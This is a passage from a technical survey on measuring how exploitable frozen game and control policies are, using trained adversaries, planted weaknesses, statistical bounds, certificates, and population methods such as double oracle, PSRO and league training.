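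They then trained the adversary in stages. It first played against AlphaZero limited to one simulation per move, and then against 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 simulations, keeping what it had learned at each stage. Its success rate reached about 90%, so the earlier estimates had been much too low. This also weakens the comparison between the two agents, because the gap between 20% and 40% may reflect how quickly the adversary learned to beat each agent rather than how vulnerable each agent was.

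### Training effort as a second measure

The amount of training an attack requires is also informative. To measure it, the evaluator saves the adversary at regular intervals, tests each saved copy on fresh episodes, and plots its success rate against the computation used so far. The effort needed to reach a chosen success rate, such as 50%, is the computation used when the curve first reaches that rate. If the curve never reaches it, the evaluator should record that the effort exceeds the budget.

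Timbers and colleagues show the value of this measure with two players in Leduc poker. One always folds and has an exploitability of 1. The other is the CFR+ algorithm stopped after seven rounds, with an exploitability of 1.01. The adversary still took noticeably longer to learn to beat the second, which plays a more complex strategy. In the preprint's Go runs, the adversary eventually learned to beat the agent at every search setting, but it took much longer when the agent searched more. This benefit of search would not be visible from the final success rates alone.

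Measured effort is an upper bound on the least effort an attack requires, because a better training method might need less. An inefficient adversary can therefore make a target look safer than it is, both by doing less damage than a better adversary would and by taking longer to do it. Comparisons between targets are meaningful only if the adversary's method, starting point and settings are the same, and even then the method may suit one target better than another.

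The evaluator also has to decide what counts as effort. An adversary that starts from the target's weights benefits from all the computation that went into training the target, and failed runs and tuning can use more computation than the run that worked. Evaluators should count queries to the target separately, since a real attacker may have plenty of computing power but few chances to probe the system. Timbers and colleagues' preprint runs used 64 specialised Google processors to play the games and 4 to train the network for a day, and the 2022 experiments needed about twice as many to play. Few evaluators could use that much hardware for every target they test.

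### Exploiting Diplomacy agents

Two groups tested Diplomacy agents in 2020 by playing one adversary against six copies of the target. Both used the version without negotiation, in which players communicate only through their moves. Seven equal players would each average a score of 14.3%, so a higher average means the adversary is exploiting the target.

Anthony and colleagues used a search method called sampled best response. The seven players' orders can combine in anywhere from 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ legal ways in a turn, and even one player has too many options to check them all, so the adversary draws a manageable set of candidates from an existing policy. It also draws B sets of moves for its six opponents from the target's policy. It then scores each candidate c by

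(1/B) Σ V(position after c and the k-th set of opposing moves),

where the sum runs over the B sets and V is a network's estimate of the adversary's eventual result. Using the same opposing moves for every candidate reduces the noise in the comparison. The adversary plays the candidate with the highest score. Its strength depends on the candidates it happens to draw and on the accuracy of V, and it looks only one turn ahead.

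The strongest version drew its candidates from both the target and a network that imitates human players, and used the target's estimates for V. The best of these adversaries scored 48% against the fully trained agents. Anthony and colleagues also tested a "few-shot" adversary, which took its candidates and estimates from elsewhere and saw only a few samples of the target's moves. As the target trained, the damage from the strongest attack changed little, but the few-shot attack did less damage. Training apparently made the agents' weaknesses harder to find without removing them.

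Gray and colleagues trained their adversaries by reinforcement learning and had to add a bonus for varied play, because training became unstable when the adversary's choices grew too predictable. Over six runs, the adversary averaged at least 54% against their "blueprint", a network that imitates human players, and at least 42% against the fast clone of SearchBot.

A search adversary scored even higher against the blueprint, 69%, but the blueprint played at a lower temperature in that test, so the scores aren't directly comparable. The top two finishers at the 2017 world championship played 35 games between them against each bot, trying to find weaknesses, and did much worse, averaging 22.5% against the blueprint. Testing with human experts alone would have made the blueprint look far safer than it was.

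The evidence on SearchBot is less conclusive. The experts averaged 5.7% against it, and the search adversary, which was designed to beat the blueprint, scored 11%. Both are below an equal share, so neither shows a weakness. Gray and colleagues argue that SearchBot is almost certainly less exploitable than its clone. That is plausible because search greatly improved its play, but the 42% against the clone is not a lower bound on SearchBot's exploitability. The direct test would be to play the finished adversary against SearchBot, which requires far fewer games than training.

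### Liar's Poker

A more recent study applies the same adversary to successive versions of one target. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) built an agent called Solly for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the main version, three players each receive three digits from 1 to 3 and take turns bidding on how often a digit appears across all the hands. If everyone challenges a bid, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid is correct and pays each of them one unit if it isn't.

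Dewey and colleagues saved copies of Solly throughout its training. Against each saved copy, they trained a new adversary for each seat at the table, with two copies of Solly in the other seats. The adversaries used deep Q-learning, which estimates the long-term reward of each possible action. Each trained for a million steps and used a small network with three layers of 64 units. A version with layers four times as wide scored no higher.

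The adversaries won about 1 unit per round against a copy of Solly with 10,000 steps of training, and about 0.25 against the later copies. A player who won every round with a successful bid would win at most 2 units per round, and a player exactly as good as Solly would average zero. The adversaries did equally well in all three seats, so bidding order did not seem to matter.

The falling curve shows that self-play made Solly harder for this kind of adversary to exploit. Because every adversary had the same budget, the later copies could have smaller weaknesses or ones that take longer to find. Plotting each adversary's score over its million training steps would help distinguish the two. If scores against the later copies were still rising at the end, 0.25 would reflect the training budget more than how exploitable Solly is.

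In the two-player version, the adversary won 56% of 1,000 hands against Solly, and elite human players won 52% of 100. The difference could easily be chance because the humans played so few hands. The adversary's result is more useful because its profit of 12 units per 100 hands was four times the standard error.

### Taking the maximum of three adversaries

Li, Wang and Jin (2026), in *Mean-Field Diffuser*, use several kinds of adversary to reduce the risk that one method fails. They train policies that control up to 10,000 interacting agents, and measure exploitability by how much a single agent can gain if it changes its policy while all the others keep theirs. (In a two-team battle game, a whole team deviates instead.)

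Li and colleagues build three adversaries for each target. Two use policy gradient methods: REINFORCE, the simplest, and PPO, which limits how far the policy can change in one update. The third is a greedy policy that looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest estimated value. Each adversary starts from a different point, trains for 50,000 episodes, and is evaluated over 1,000. Well before training ends, further episodes improve the adversaries by no more than 1%. Li and colleagues take the highest of the three scores as their estimate, which they correctly describe as a lower bound.

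Apart from sampling error, taking the maximum never gives a worse bound than using any one of the three adversaries. Here it added little, since PPO and the greedy policy each recovered at least 97% of REINFORCE's score in two environments and at least 94% in the battle game. The published procedure doesn't mention re-evaluating the winning adversary on fresh episodes, so some of the maximum may be luck, but the effect should be small with 1,000 episodes and only three candidates.

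A figure caption in the paper calls the estimate a "tight" lower bound, but the agreement between the adversaries doesn't establish that it is tight. Three methods can reach similar scores because each is close to the best response, or because all of them miss the same attack. A one-step greedy policy is poorly suited to finding an attack that requires early sacrifices. REINFORCE and PPO learn by trial and error from rewards, so neither is likely to find an attack that gives no reward until its last step.

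## Checking whether the adversary was strong enough

When a trained adversary beats the target, anyone can replay the attack and confirm the weakness. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes attackers that trained until they stopped improving and then won more than half their games against every frozen policy in the comparison. These wins showed that none of the policies was close to an equilibrium. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the target may be hard to beat or the adversary may be too weak.

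Researchers who study image classifiers have often met this problem. An adversarial example is an image changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. Researchers have proposed hundreds of defences against such images, and stronger attacks later broke most of them. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a claim of robustness to a theorem and the failed attack to its proof. A flaw in the attack leaves the claim unsupported, even if nobody has yet beaten the defence.

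### Targets with a known worst case

The easiest check is to run the same training procedure against targets whose worst case the evaluator already knows. In the game with two servers, the best response scans server A first and wins 81% of the time. An adversary that ends close to 81% passes the check. One that stalls at 70% has probably learned to attack server B at once instead of scanning server A first.

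In a large simulator, the evaluator can rarely do an exact calculation for the real target, but can add targets with obvious faults, such as a network defender that never acts. If the adversary fails against these, the code has an error, the reward encourages the wrong behaviour, or the learning method does not work in the simulator.

Testing an adversary against one easy target is not enough. The adversary in the preprint by Timbers and colleagues won nearly all it could from a poker player that acts at random, but only 69% of what it could from one that always calls. A varied set of targets is better, such as the flawed poker players that Murgoci and colleagues built, each with an exactly calculated maximum loss.

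### Planted weaknesses

Easy targets may have little in common with the real one, so Zimmermann and colleagues modify the real target so that some attack is guaranteed to succeed, then check whether the original attack does.

One check of an attack's strength generates many slightly altered copies of each test image and at least one copy altered by the maximum amount the attacker is allowed. It keeps every layer of the network except the last, and trains a new last layer to put the slightly altered copies in one class and the maximally altered ones in another. If the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, each maximally altered copy is an adversarial example. The attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images.

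Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 failed. In one, the attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. The evaluators had not frozen parts of the target network, which kept adjusting during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze those parts and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted weakness every time. The defence's accuracy under attack fell from the reported 60% to 1% or less.

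Another defence used a detector to reject suspicious images, but the attack in its evaluation ignored the detector. An attack that took the detector into account cut the defence's accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%. An attack that ignores the detector could pass the first test by luck if the detector rarely reacts to the modified classifier, so attacks on such defences must also pass a second test by setting off the detector.

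Any attack can pass if the planted weakness is too easy to find, but a good attack may fail if it is harder to find than real weaknesses. Zimmermann and colleagues start with the hardest version and make it easier until the attack succeeds almost every time. They then compare the attack with random guessing that uses about the same number of tries. Random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time for one of the two flawed evaluations that passed, so passing was weak evidence that its attack was strong.

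The other flawed evaluation passed because its attack worked, but the evaluators had used it wrongly. The attack tried to change whatever label the classifier gave, so it sometimes corrected labels that were already wrong. The test could not detect this error because its modified classifiers make no mistakes on unaltered images. Passing is therefore necessary but not sufficient, and failing doesn't invalidate an attack's successes, since four of the improved attacks that broke defences also failed the test.

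The same idea works for a frozen policy. The evaluator can add a rule that switches off the target's defences after Red makes a particular sequence of moves, and leave everything else unchanged. If the sequence has three moves and Red has ten options each time, a random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. An adversary that makes one random attempt per episode has a 37% chance of missing it in 1,000 episodes.

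Several planted weaknesses of different kinds give better evidence than one. If separate training runs find all 20 of 20 randomly chosen weaknesses, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the procedure finds at least 86% of weaknesses of that sort. This figure may not apply to the real target, because its weaknesses may be of another sort.

### Unfair advantages

An evaluator can also give the adversary advantages that no real attacker would have, such as a view of the target's hidden state, unlimited ammunition or much more time. If the adversary still fails, something is probably wrong with the training or the simulator. Zimmermann and colleagues cite a similar warning sign from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences: an attack fails even when it can alter the image without limit.

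In the two-server game, an adversary that can see which server is real should win every time. If it wins only 80% of the time, hidden information cannot be the reason, so the evaluator should look for a fault in the reward, the controls or the rule that records a win.

Removing the adversary's advantages one at a time can also show what it has failed to learn. Suppose the adversary wins every episode when it sees the real server but only 30% when it has to rely on scans. The known best response wins 81%, so the adversary has not learned to use the scans. In a large simulator, where nobody knows the best response's win rate, the same drop could mean that seeing the real server is valuable or that the adversary learns badly without it.

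### Success as the training budget grows

An adversary whose success rate is still rising needs more training, so the evaluator should keep doubling the budget until the curve levels off.

A curve can look level because the measurements are too noisy. With 400 test episodes at each of two budgets and success rates near 50%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a real improvement of five points could go unnoticed. Cutting the standard error to half a point requires 20,000 episodes at each budget.

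A flat training curve is also meaningless if the adversary has never won, as apparently happened against the later copies of Timbers and colleagues' chess agent. That adversary's curve would have stayed at zero even with moderately more training.

Many studies instead give adversaries a fixed amount of training. For games too large for exact calculation, Holeček and Lisý trained ten adversaries for each side, each for 3,000 learning steps, and tested each one over 100,000 games. They added the results of the best adversary for each side to get a lower bound on NashConv. In the 13-card version of Goofspiel, the bound averaged 0.36 for agents trained with R-NaD alone and 0.17 for agents that also trained inside a learned model of the game.

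Holeček and Lisý warn that such values are comparable only between methods tested with the same budget. Even then, the comparison is fair only if the adversaries came about equally close to a best response against both kinds of agent. If one kind has weaknesses that are just as large but take longer to find, that kind will look safer. Testing a few agents of each kind with several times the budget would show whether the gap persists.

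### Different seeds, settings and algorithms

Repeating the training guards against bad luck, but failure to find an attack is convincing only after many runs. If each run has a 20% chance of discovering a winning attack, five runs will all miss it 33% of the time, and ten runs will all miss it 11% of the time. It takes fourteen runs to bring that below 5%.

The settings of the training algorithm can matter as much as the seed. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences for reinforcement-learning agents against 432 versions of one attack method, each with different settings. The most damaging 5% of settings, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little between defences, so an attacker tuned against one was often poorly tuned for another. If a developer tunes an adversary on an old system and reuses its settings on a new one, the new system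 may therefore look more robust only because the settings suit it less well.

Timbers and colleagues varied their adversary's settings one at a time in small games. The number of simulations it ran before each move made a very large difference, while the network design and most other settings made little. They did not tune these settings for chess or Go because the runs required too much computation.

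Using several algorithms protects against a flaw in any one of them, unless they all share it. For example, methods that learn by trial and error may all miss an attack that gives no reward until its last step.

### Simple scripted attacks

If a crude script does better against the target than the trained adversary does, by more than sampling error, the trained adversary is not a best response, and the evaluator should report the script's result.

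*Learning to Contest* (2026) studies six agents that share a resource and have to discourage any one of them from taking more than its share. A score of 1 means a selfish agent gains nothing extra, and a group with no protection scores 6. Against trained selfish agents, the best protected group scored between 1.20 and 1.51, with the lowest score when competition for the resource was highest.

But at high levels of competition, where the group had seemed safest, a script that always claimed the resource took more than the trained agents did. Testing with the trained agents had therefore overstated the group's safety most at these levels. The group could deter the trained agents by contesting their claims, but the script kept claiming regardless.

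The evaluator should run scripted attackers, which take little effort, and every attacker already in the payoff table. People can also try to beat the target, as they did in *Reinforcement Learning*.

### The drone-swarm study

*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) shows how easily an exploitability comparison can go wrong. In its simulation, 25 Blue drones try to reach a place that Red defends with three air-defence sites and three mobile interceptors. Jiang trained one Blue policy against scripted interceptors and another by PSRO, in which each side trains against a growing collection of the other's policies. Jiang then froze each Blue policy and trained a Red interceptor policy against it from scratch.

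The first comparison used a faulty reward, which penalised drones for coming within range of Red's sensors and gave them nothing for completing the mission. The drones also had no information about where their objective was. Both Blue policies learned to stay away from the objective, and small differences in how they did so made the PSRO policy appear about ten times less exploitable than the other.

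Every trained method had a mission success rate of exactly zero in every run. Jiang argues that such a uniform result indicates a fault in the design rather than too little training. He gave the drones the objective's location, rewarded them for reaching it and limited the penalty to areas where Red could shoot them down. He also lowered the share of the swarm that had to arrive together from 50% to 30%. He then repeated the comparison and withdrew the tenfold figure.

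| Blue policy | Red's mean reward | Standard deviation over 20 episodes | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against scripted interceptors | −0.39 | 1.08 | 0.24 | −0.90 to 0.12 |
| Trained by PSRO | +0.24 | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.09 to 0.39 |

The two results differ by 0.63, about 2.5 standard errors, so the Red policy trained against the PSRO Blue probably did better than its counterpart, although Jiang describes both results as close to zero and not clearly separated. Jiang had expected the opposite. But the standard errors cover only the variation between episodes, and another training run might have produced a much better or worse attacker in either case.

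The bigger problem is the training budget. Each attacker had 80 updates of eight episodes, or 640 episodes, while the Blue policy that trained against scripted interceptors had 600 updates. In one diagnostic run with the corrected reward, a Blue policy had no mission successes in its first 200 updates. The interceptors' task is different and may be easier to learn, but the study doesn't show that 80 updates are enough, and Jiang acknowledges that they may not be.

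The comparison is also hard to interpret because the two target policies had very different success rates. The PSRO Blue completed its mission in at most 1% of episodes, compared with 23% to 35% for the other policy. An attacker can hardly reduce a success rate of 1%, so a small further drop would not show that the policy is robust. A simple rule-based controller completed the mission every time against the scripted interceptors, which shows that a much higher success rate was possible, at least against that opponent.

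These results therefore don't show that either Blue policy is robust. The positive figure also doesn't show that the PSRO policy is especially vulnerable, because zero on this scale is not the result of optimal play. The next steps would be to train several attackers against each Blue policy with 160, 320 and 640 updates, and to include the scripted interceptors and a Blue policy with a planted weakness.

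### What a negative exploitability means

Li and Huang note that true exploitability cannot be negative, because a best response always wins at least the game value. A negative estimate can have three causes.

A weak adversary can make the estimate uninformative. If an evaluator tests B1 in the invented table against only R1, the estimate of B1's exploitability is 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5. R1 did much worse than R4, which guarantees Red a success rate of 0.6 against any defender. The estimate is still a valid lower bound, but it is useless because exploitability is never negative.

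Another is sampling error. If an attacker's true success rate equals the game value, about half of all tests will give a negative estimate.

The third is that Jiang's "exploitability gap" is Red's average reward without the game value subtracted, so it isn't exploitability. Red's reward is the negative of Blue's, which combines mission progress, survival, Red's losses, time and risk. If the game favours Blue, even a perfect attacker could average −0.39. If the game value were −1 for Red, that result would mean Blue's exploitability was at least 0.61, apart from sampling error.

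An evaluator who gets a negative estimate should report it unchanged and look for the cause. Rounding it up to zero would make the defender look perfect when the measurement had failed. The evaluator can check the new adversary's strength by comparing it with the Red policies that the target trained against, since a best response to the target would do at least as well as any of them.

### How many episodes are enough

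Suppose an adversary never succeeds in n independent episodes. If its true success rate is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest success rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence, approximately 3/n.

| Episodes with no success | Upper limit on that adversary's success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
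| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 300 failures, the evaluator can say that this adversary succeeds no more than about 1% of the time. That limit doesn't apply to other adversaries. B1 could stop this adversary in all 300 episodes and still lose to R3 90% of the time. Running more episodes would tighten the limit for this adversary but wouldn't make R3 any more likely to appear.

The episodes must also be independent. If the simulator and both policies are deterministic and every episode starts the same way, 300 episodes contain no more information than one.

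An evaluator who tests many adversaries and reports the best score makes the opposite error and overestimates their strength. Suppose 20 adversaries each succeed 30% of the time, and the evaluator measures each one over 50 episodes. Each measured rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. On average, the highest of 20 such measurements is 1.87 standard errors above the true rate, so the top-scoring adversary will appear to succeed about 42% of the time. With 100 adversaries, it would be about 46%.

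Picking the best of 20 attempts and scoring it on the same episodes used to pick it makes the target look worse than it is, so a claimed lower bound on the target's worst case may be false. Testing the winner on new episodes removes this bias. Without a new test, the evaluator has to widen the margin of error to allow for all 20 attempts. If the winner succeeded in 21 of its 50 episodes, the wider margin would put the 95% lower limit on its success rate at about 23%.

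Short tests can also pick the wrong winner. If one of the 20 adversaries has a true success rate of 40% and the others 30%, the best one will come first in only about 40% of such tests. It is safer to send the top five to a longer second round, choose the winner there and then measure its success rate on a third set of episodes.

Selection bias shrinks as the number of test games grows. Holeček and Lisý also took the best of ten adversaries, but they tested each one over 100,000 games. If each game scores between −1 and 1, choosing the highest result raises the estimate by at most about 0.005 on average, which is small compared with the bounds of 0.17 and 0.36 they reported for Goofspiel.

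### Upper bounds on the worst case

The checks so far can make it more believable that an adversary is close to a best response, but they cannot prove it. A proof requires an upper bound on any attacker's success rate. Exact calculation gives one in small games. In their comparison of game-playing algorithms, Li and colleagues limited exact calculation to games with at most 100,000 information states, and they describe the bounds available in larger games as heuristic rather than certified.

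Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, showed that exploring only part of a game is sometimes enough to get a guaranteed bound. Their method gives each unexplored branch the highest and lowest payoffs it could have. To bound what Red can achieve, it assumes Red gets the highest payoff in every unexplored branch, then calculates Red's best response. The explored part and the strategies together form a certificate, which anyone can check without exploring the rest of the game.

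Suppose Red has two opening moves against a frozen target. After the first, the target gives its usual reply 98% of the time, and Red can then succeed at most 40% of the time. Nobody has explored what follows the target's rare reply, so we count it as a certain success for Red. Red's success rate after this opening is then at most 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.412. But if nobody has explored the second opening, the overall bound is 1, because Red could choose that opening every time. A certificate can therefore be useful without covering the target's rare replies, as long as it covers every move Red might make.

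Zhang and Sandholm found exact equilibria with certificates in several games. The certificate covered 9.4% of the positions in a 13-card version of Leduc poker and 13.3% in six-card Goofspiel. They also proved that small certificates don't always exist. In repeated matching pennies, where two players each choose heads or tails and only one of them learns the other's choices, a certificate of near-optimal play must include almost the whole game. Even when a small certificate exists, finding it can take time that grows exponentially with its size.

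These experiments assumed that the program could examine any position and knew the exact probabilities of chance events. Most simulators can only play episodes from the beginning. Zhang and Sandholm's second 2020 paper, *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, handles this case by estimating the probabilities from the episodes and adding a margin of error at each chance event. As a fraction of the range of possible payoffs, the margin is

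√((k ln 2 + ln(t²Cn)) / (2m)),

where k is the number of possible outcomes, m is how often the event has occurred, t is the total number of episodes, C is the number of chance events explored so far and n is the number of players. All the resulting bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − 2/t².

The margins are large. With two players, 10,000 episodes and 100 chance events, the margin is 11% of the payoff range for a two-outcome event that has occurred 1,000 times. The overall bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, and Zhang and Sandholm prove that no method can shrink it at a fundamentally faster rate. They tested the method on games with about 54,000 and 166,000 positions. It produced informative bounds, meaning only that they were smaller than the whole range of payoffs, in fewer episodes than there were positions.

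Combat simulations are far too large for this method. In Jiang's simulation, an episode lasts up to 200 steps, and chance decides whether each shot hits. Even one event with two outcomes per step would allow 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, different histories, so almost every situation would occur only once in testing. In the example above, the margin for an event seen once is 3.5 times the whole payoff range, so the certificate would leave Red's success rate anywhere between 0% and 100%. The method also needs a complete list of Red's possible actions in each situation, which is impossible in the many simulators that allow continuous actions.

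Another way to get an upper bound is to make Red's task easier until we can calculate its best result exactly. In the two-server game, letting Red see the real server gives a bound of 100%, which is valid but far above the true worst case of 81%. A trained adversary with the same advantage would not provide an upper bound, because it might not use the advantage fully.

Upper bounds are more practical for payoff tables. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) estimates equilibria after measuring only part of a table, and bounds their exploitability four to six times more tightly than the standard bound does. The researchers checked the bounds in 240 runs on tables with 21 policies per side, measuring between 5% and 70% of each table. But such bounds cover only the policies in the table. If R3 were missing from the invented table, B1 would appear to have a worst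 case of 0.6 and an exploitability of zero, even if every other entry were measured perfectly.

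## Growing a population of adversaries and defenders

A defender looks safe if the table lacks an attacker that can beat it, so evaluators keep training new attackers and developers keep training new defenders to stop them. In the simplest approach, each side trains only against the other's latest policy.

In the invented game, this follows the cycle of best responses, from B1 to R3, B3, R2, B2, R1 and back to B1. Every new attacker gets through 90% of the time and every new defender stops 90% of attacks, so each training run looks like a success although neither side has improved. The cycle also never reaches R4, because R4 isn't the best response to any single defender.

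Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, point out that self-play, where an agent trains against itself, assumes that a policy that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions, which is false when strategies form cycles. Learning gradually doesn't prevent cycling. Martin and Sandholm (2025), in *ApproxED*, give the example of a game where one player picks a number x, the other picks y, and the first player's payoff is xy. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, but two players who keep adjusting their numbers at the same time circle around it forever. Whenever x changes sign, the second player has to relearn a response it already knew. One of Martin and Sandholm's remedies is to keep several candidate responses for each player, so that an old one is still available when it becomes useful again.

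Training against only the latest opponent can still produce a good policy along the way. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for two simulated wind turbines against an adversary that falsified their sensor readings. They compared an "arms race", in which each side met only the latest opponent, with training against a pool of all earlier adversaries and with simultaneous self-play. The arms race caused obvious forgetting. One of its controllers could no longer handle ordinary sensor noise, and another did badly with accurate sensors. But it also produced the best controller, which generated 8% more power than unsteered turbines even in its worst test. The other controllers' worst results were losses of 32% and 39%.

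That controller was the seventh in the sequence, and later ones were worse, so an evaluator who kept only the latest controller would have discarded the seventh. Luck may explain some of its lead, because Quick and colleagues selected it for its high average against the trained adversaries and tested it in only five wind conditions.

### Double oracle

Double oracle keeps every policy and trains new ones against mixtures of the old. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, trace it to a 2003 paper by McMahan and colleagues on robust planning. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and each side has one. The method repeats four steps:

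1. Solve the current payoff table to get an equilibrium mixture for each side.
2. Find Red's best response to Blue's mixture and Blue's best response to Red's mixture, considering every policy in the full game.
3. Add each response to the table if it does better than the policies already there, and fill in the new cells.
4. Stop when neither side can gain.

The invented game takes six rounds if the evaluator starts with only B1 and R1.

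| Round | Blue policies | Red policies | Value of the table | Blue's mixture | Best attack on that mixture | Policy added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B1 | R1 | 0.1 | B1 | R3, 0.9 | R3 |
| 2 | B1 | R1, R3 | 0.9 | B1 | R3, 0.9 | B3 |
| 3 | B1, B3 | R1, R3 | 0.367 | ⅓ B1, ⅔ B3 | R2, 0.767 | R2 |
| 4 | B1, B3 | R1, R2, R3 | 0.633 | ⅔ B1, ⅓ B3 | R2 or R3, 0.633 | B2 |
| 5 | B1, B2, B3 | R1, R2, R3 | 0.5 | Equal | R4, 0.6 | R4 |
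| 6 | B1, B2, B3 | All four | 0.6 | Equal | R4, 0.6 | None |

The table's value rises when Red gains a useful policy and falls when Blue does. In round 3, Red's success rate in the table is 0.367, but R2 would succeed against Blue's mixture with probability 0.5/3 + 2(0.9)/3 = 0.767. The table doesn't show this because R2 isn't in it yet. Balduzzi and colleagues make the same point with rock-paper-scissors, where someone who has seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is simply better.

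The two best responses also bound the true game value. In round 3, Red can get at most 0.767 against Blue's mixture, and Red's mixture gets at least 0.367 whatever Blue plays, so the value lies between the two. By round 5, the range has narrowed to between 0.5 and 0.6.

The first round already found B1's worst attacker. For an evaluator testing B1, the later rounds add only the game value, which is needed to calculate B1's exploitability, and R4, which would be a good test for a future defender that randomises.

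In any finite two-player zero-sum game, double oracle eventually reaches an equilibrium, but it may have to add every policy first, as it did here. In *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove that for any method that chooses the training mixture from the current table alone, they can construct a game with N policies in which it either never reaches an equilibrium or needs at least N − 1 rounds. A method that knew the rest of the payoffs could solve some of these games much faster. With 100 policies and an equilibrium that uses only three, five rounds could be enough instead of 99. They built each game to defeat a particular method, so the result doesn't show that typical games are this hard.

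### Policy-space response oracles

In a large game, nobody can search every policy for an exact best response. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact search with reinforcement learning and called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO. Each side starts with a policy that moves at random. To train a new attacker, the program draws a defender from Blue's mixture at the start of each episode without identifying it to the attacker. After many episodes, the program freezes the attacker, adds it to the population and estimates the new payoffs by simulation. Bighashdel and colleagues list applications including chess, football simulations, satellite jamming and air combat beyond visual range, and researchers have also used the method in cyber defence.

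The stopping rule is now only as reliable as the training. If Red's learning algorithm failed to find R4 in round 5, PSRO would stop there and report a game value of 0.5. Bighashdel and colleagues call such a result a "resource-bounded" equilibrium, meaning that training found no way to improve on it with the available computing power. The earlier checks on an adversary's strength therefore all apply to the last attackers PSRO trained, and an evaluator should repeat the final round with new seeds and more computing power.

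Training only against an equilibrium mixture can also leave gaps. In round 6, Red's mixture is R4 alone, so a new defender trained against it would never meet R3 and might have no defence against R3. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the population a minimum probability. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* goes further in the same direction.

This 2026 paper trains a learning rule over six rounds, adding a new exploiter in each. It mixes the accumulated exploiters with copies of the rule, naive learners and fixed strategies.

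The payoff table takes more games to fill as the population grows. With 20 policies on each side, adding one more to each creates 41 new pairings. At 2,500 games per pairing, that is 102,500 games before the next round of training can start. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, avoid the table by continually shifting the opposing mixture, while the new policy trains, towards whichever existing policies do best against it. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, they report similar exploitability to earlier PSRO methods in a fiftieth of the time and with a tenth of the data. PSRO's extra computation can also fail to be worthwhile, since ordinary policy gradient methods usually beat it in Rudolph and colleagues' exact comparison.

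### Fictitious play and leagues

In fictitious play, an older method, each side responds to the average of the other side's past policies. Lanctot and colleagues show that it differs from double oracle only in how it weights those policies. Fictitious play weights them equally, double oracle uses the equilibrium weights, and the circular schedule puts all the weight on the latest policy. In the invented game, fictitious play does find R4 once Blue's past defenders are mixed evenly enough that no other attacker succeeds more than 60% of the time.

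It needs no payoff table, so it is cheap to run, and it gives an evaluator attackers that remember old defenders. But it spends much of its training on opponents that teach it little. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the waste on past versions that are too weak or too strong. Prioritised fictitious self-play reduces it by choosing opponents according to recent results. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains, agent A meets a frozen opponent B with probability

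f(P(A beats B)) / Σ f(P(A beats C)),

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents C. If f(p) = 1 − p, an opponent that A beats 10% of the time appears nine times as often as one that A beats 90% of the time.

League training, which DeepMind used for AlphaStar, adds agents trained only to find weaknesses. The main agents train against a wide range of opponents. Main exploiters train against the main agents, and league exploiters train to find strategies that beat the league as a whole. An exploiter can be useful even if it plays poorly in general, as the adversary trained against KataGo did, because the league keeps a frozen copy that the main agents must learn to beat.

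A league supplies a test with attackers that specialise in exploiting different weaknesses. *Learning to Contest* gives some evidence that these attackers also improve the defence.

In that study, the groups that best resisted trained selfish agents had trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters, and they scored between 1.20 and 1.51. Groups that had trained against a fixed selfish script scored between 1.90 and 2.24.

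Leagues take a lot of computation, and a small one may lose the variety that makes it useful. AlphaStar's league trained for 44 days on 3,072 specialised processor cores and 50,400 ordinary ones. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, tried the same method but generated games only about 1/73 as fast. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the other agents in the league used only a few types of unit. Han and colleagues restored the variety by starting some exploiters from networks trained on human games that featured particular units or strategies. With this and other changes, their agent trained for 57 days on 144 graphics processors and then won 35 of 36 games against four expert players.

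Some teams use a simpler arrangement. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 75% of a racing agent's opponents were its own earlier versions and the rest came from a fixed league of varied drivers. This takes much less compute than training exploiters continuously, but the drivers in a fixed league don't learn to exploit the agent's new weaknesses.

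### Measuring a whole population

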